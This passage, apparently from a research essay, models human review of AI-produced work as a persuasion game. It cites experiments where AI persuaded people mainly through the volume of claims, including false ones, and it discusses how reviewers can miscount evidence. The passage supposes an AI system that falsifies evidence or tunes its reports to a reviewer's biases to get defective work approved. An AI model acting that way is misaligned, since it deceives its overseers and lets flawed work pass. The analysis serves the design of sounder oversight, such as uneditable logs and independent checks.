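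The reviewer could discover fabrication by looking at the work itself, but not by reading the report more carefully or by getting a better summary of it. Making evidence easier to read, which helped when the sender was honest, therefore helps here only if something outside the model prevents the system from falsifying the evidence, such as logs it can't edit.

People may also be bad at noticing false claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. AI systems or people tried to change someone's views on British policy or, in the last experiment, to raise money for charity. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare, and they moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale,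 compared with a chat about something nonpolitical. The AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. When the experimenters limited it to a debater's message length and writing speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Listeners were hardly more likely to suspect lying when a larger share of a persuader's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

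These listeners gave such claims a good deal of weight, whereas a Bayesian who knew that her partner was trying to persuade her and could say anything would give them little. The experiments differ from the reviewer's job, though, because people were rating policies in a conversation, had no defects to find and lost nothing by being wrong. Among those who answered again after five to ten months, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but such fading would do little to protect a reviewer, who decides as soon as she has finished reading.

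Hackenburg and colleagues' results give some support for limiting the length of reports, since the AI persuaded less when its messages were short. The evidence on tailoring reports to individual reviewers is less consistent. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), one experiment found messages tailored to a person's psychological profile significantly more persuasive, while another found that personalisation made little difference.

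### Reviewers who miscount the evidence

Listeners who respond to the number of claims may be counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose a report presents one test result in two ways and the reviewer treats the two versions as independent findings. If the result is four times as likely for sound work as for defective work, she acts as though it were 16 times as likely. A reviewer who distrusts machines might make the opposite mistake and act as though it were only twice as likely.

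*Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) reviews a model by Geoffroy de Clippel and Xu Zhang that allows for such errors. In many cases the reviewer's belief is a fixed distortion of the belief Bayes' rule would give. The sender can then still choose among correct posteriors that average to the prior, and concavification still works if the graph is based on what the reviewer would do at the distorted belief.

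In the worked example, a system that knew the reviewer's belief was distorted would adjust its evidence accordingly. The table assumes that she decides when to check by applying the same threshold as before to her distorted belief.

| Defective share of approvals | Gives evidence half its weight | Bayesian | Counts evidence twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking impossible | 1.8% | 10% | 21% |
| λ = 5 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 13% |
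| λ = 2 | less than 0.01% | 0.4% | 5.1% |

The results vary greatly across the columns. A reviewer who counts evidence twice loses money even at λ = 5, where a Bayesian does well. But cheaper checking lowers the share of defects in every column, so the value of an independent check doesn't depend on her being Bayesian.

Some errors in deciding when to check also help her. About a third of the people in the jar experiment bought more evidence when they should have guessed at once. If a third of reviewers at λ = 5 checked work they should have approved immediately, and learned the truth, the defective share would fall from 3.5% to 2.3%.

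Only experiments with human reviewers can show how they weigh an AI system's reports when mistakes have consequences for them. Simulation is cheaper. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) uses language models in place of people, and instructs one kind of simulated receiver to apply Bayes' rule and always choose the best action. This receiver can show whether a system has found the theory's best signal, but not whether a tired person would count the same result twice.
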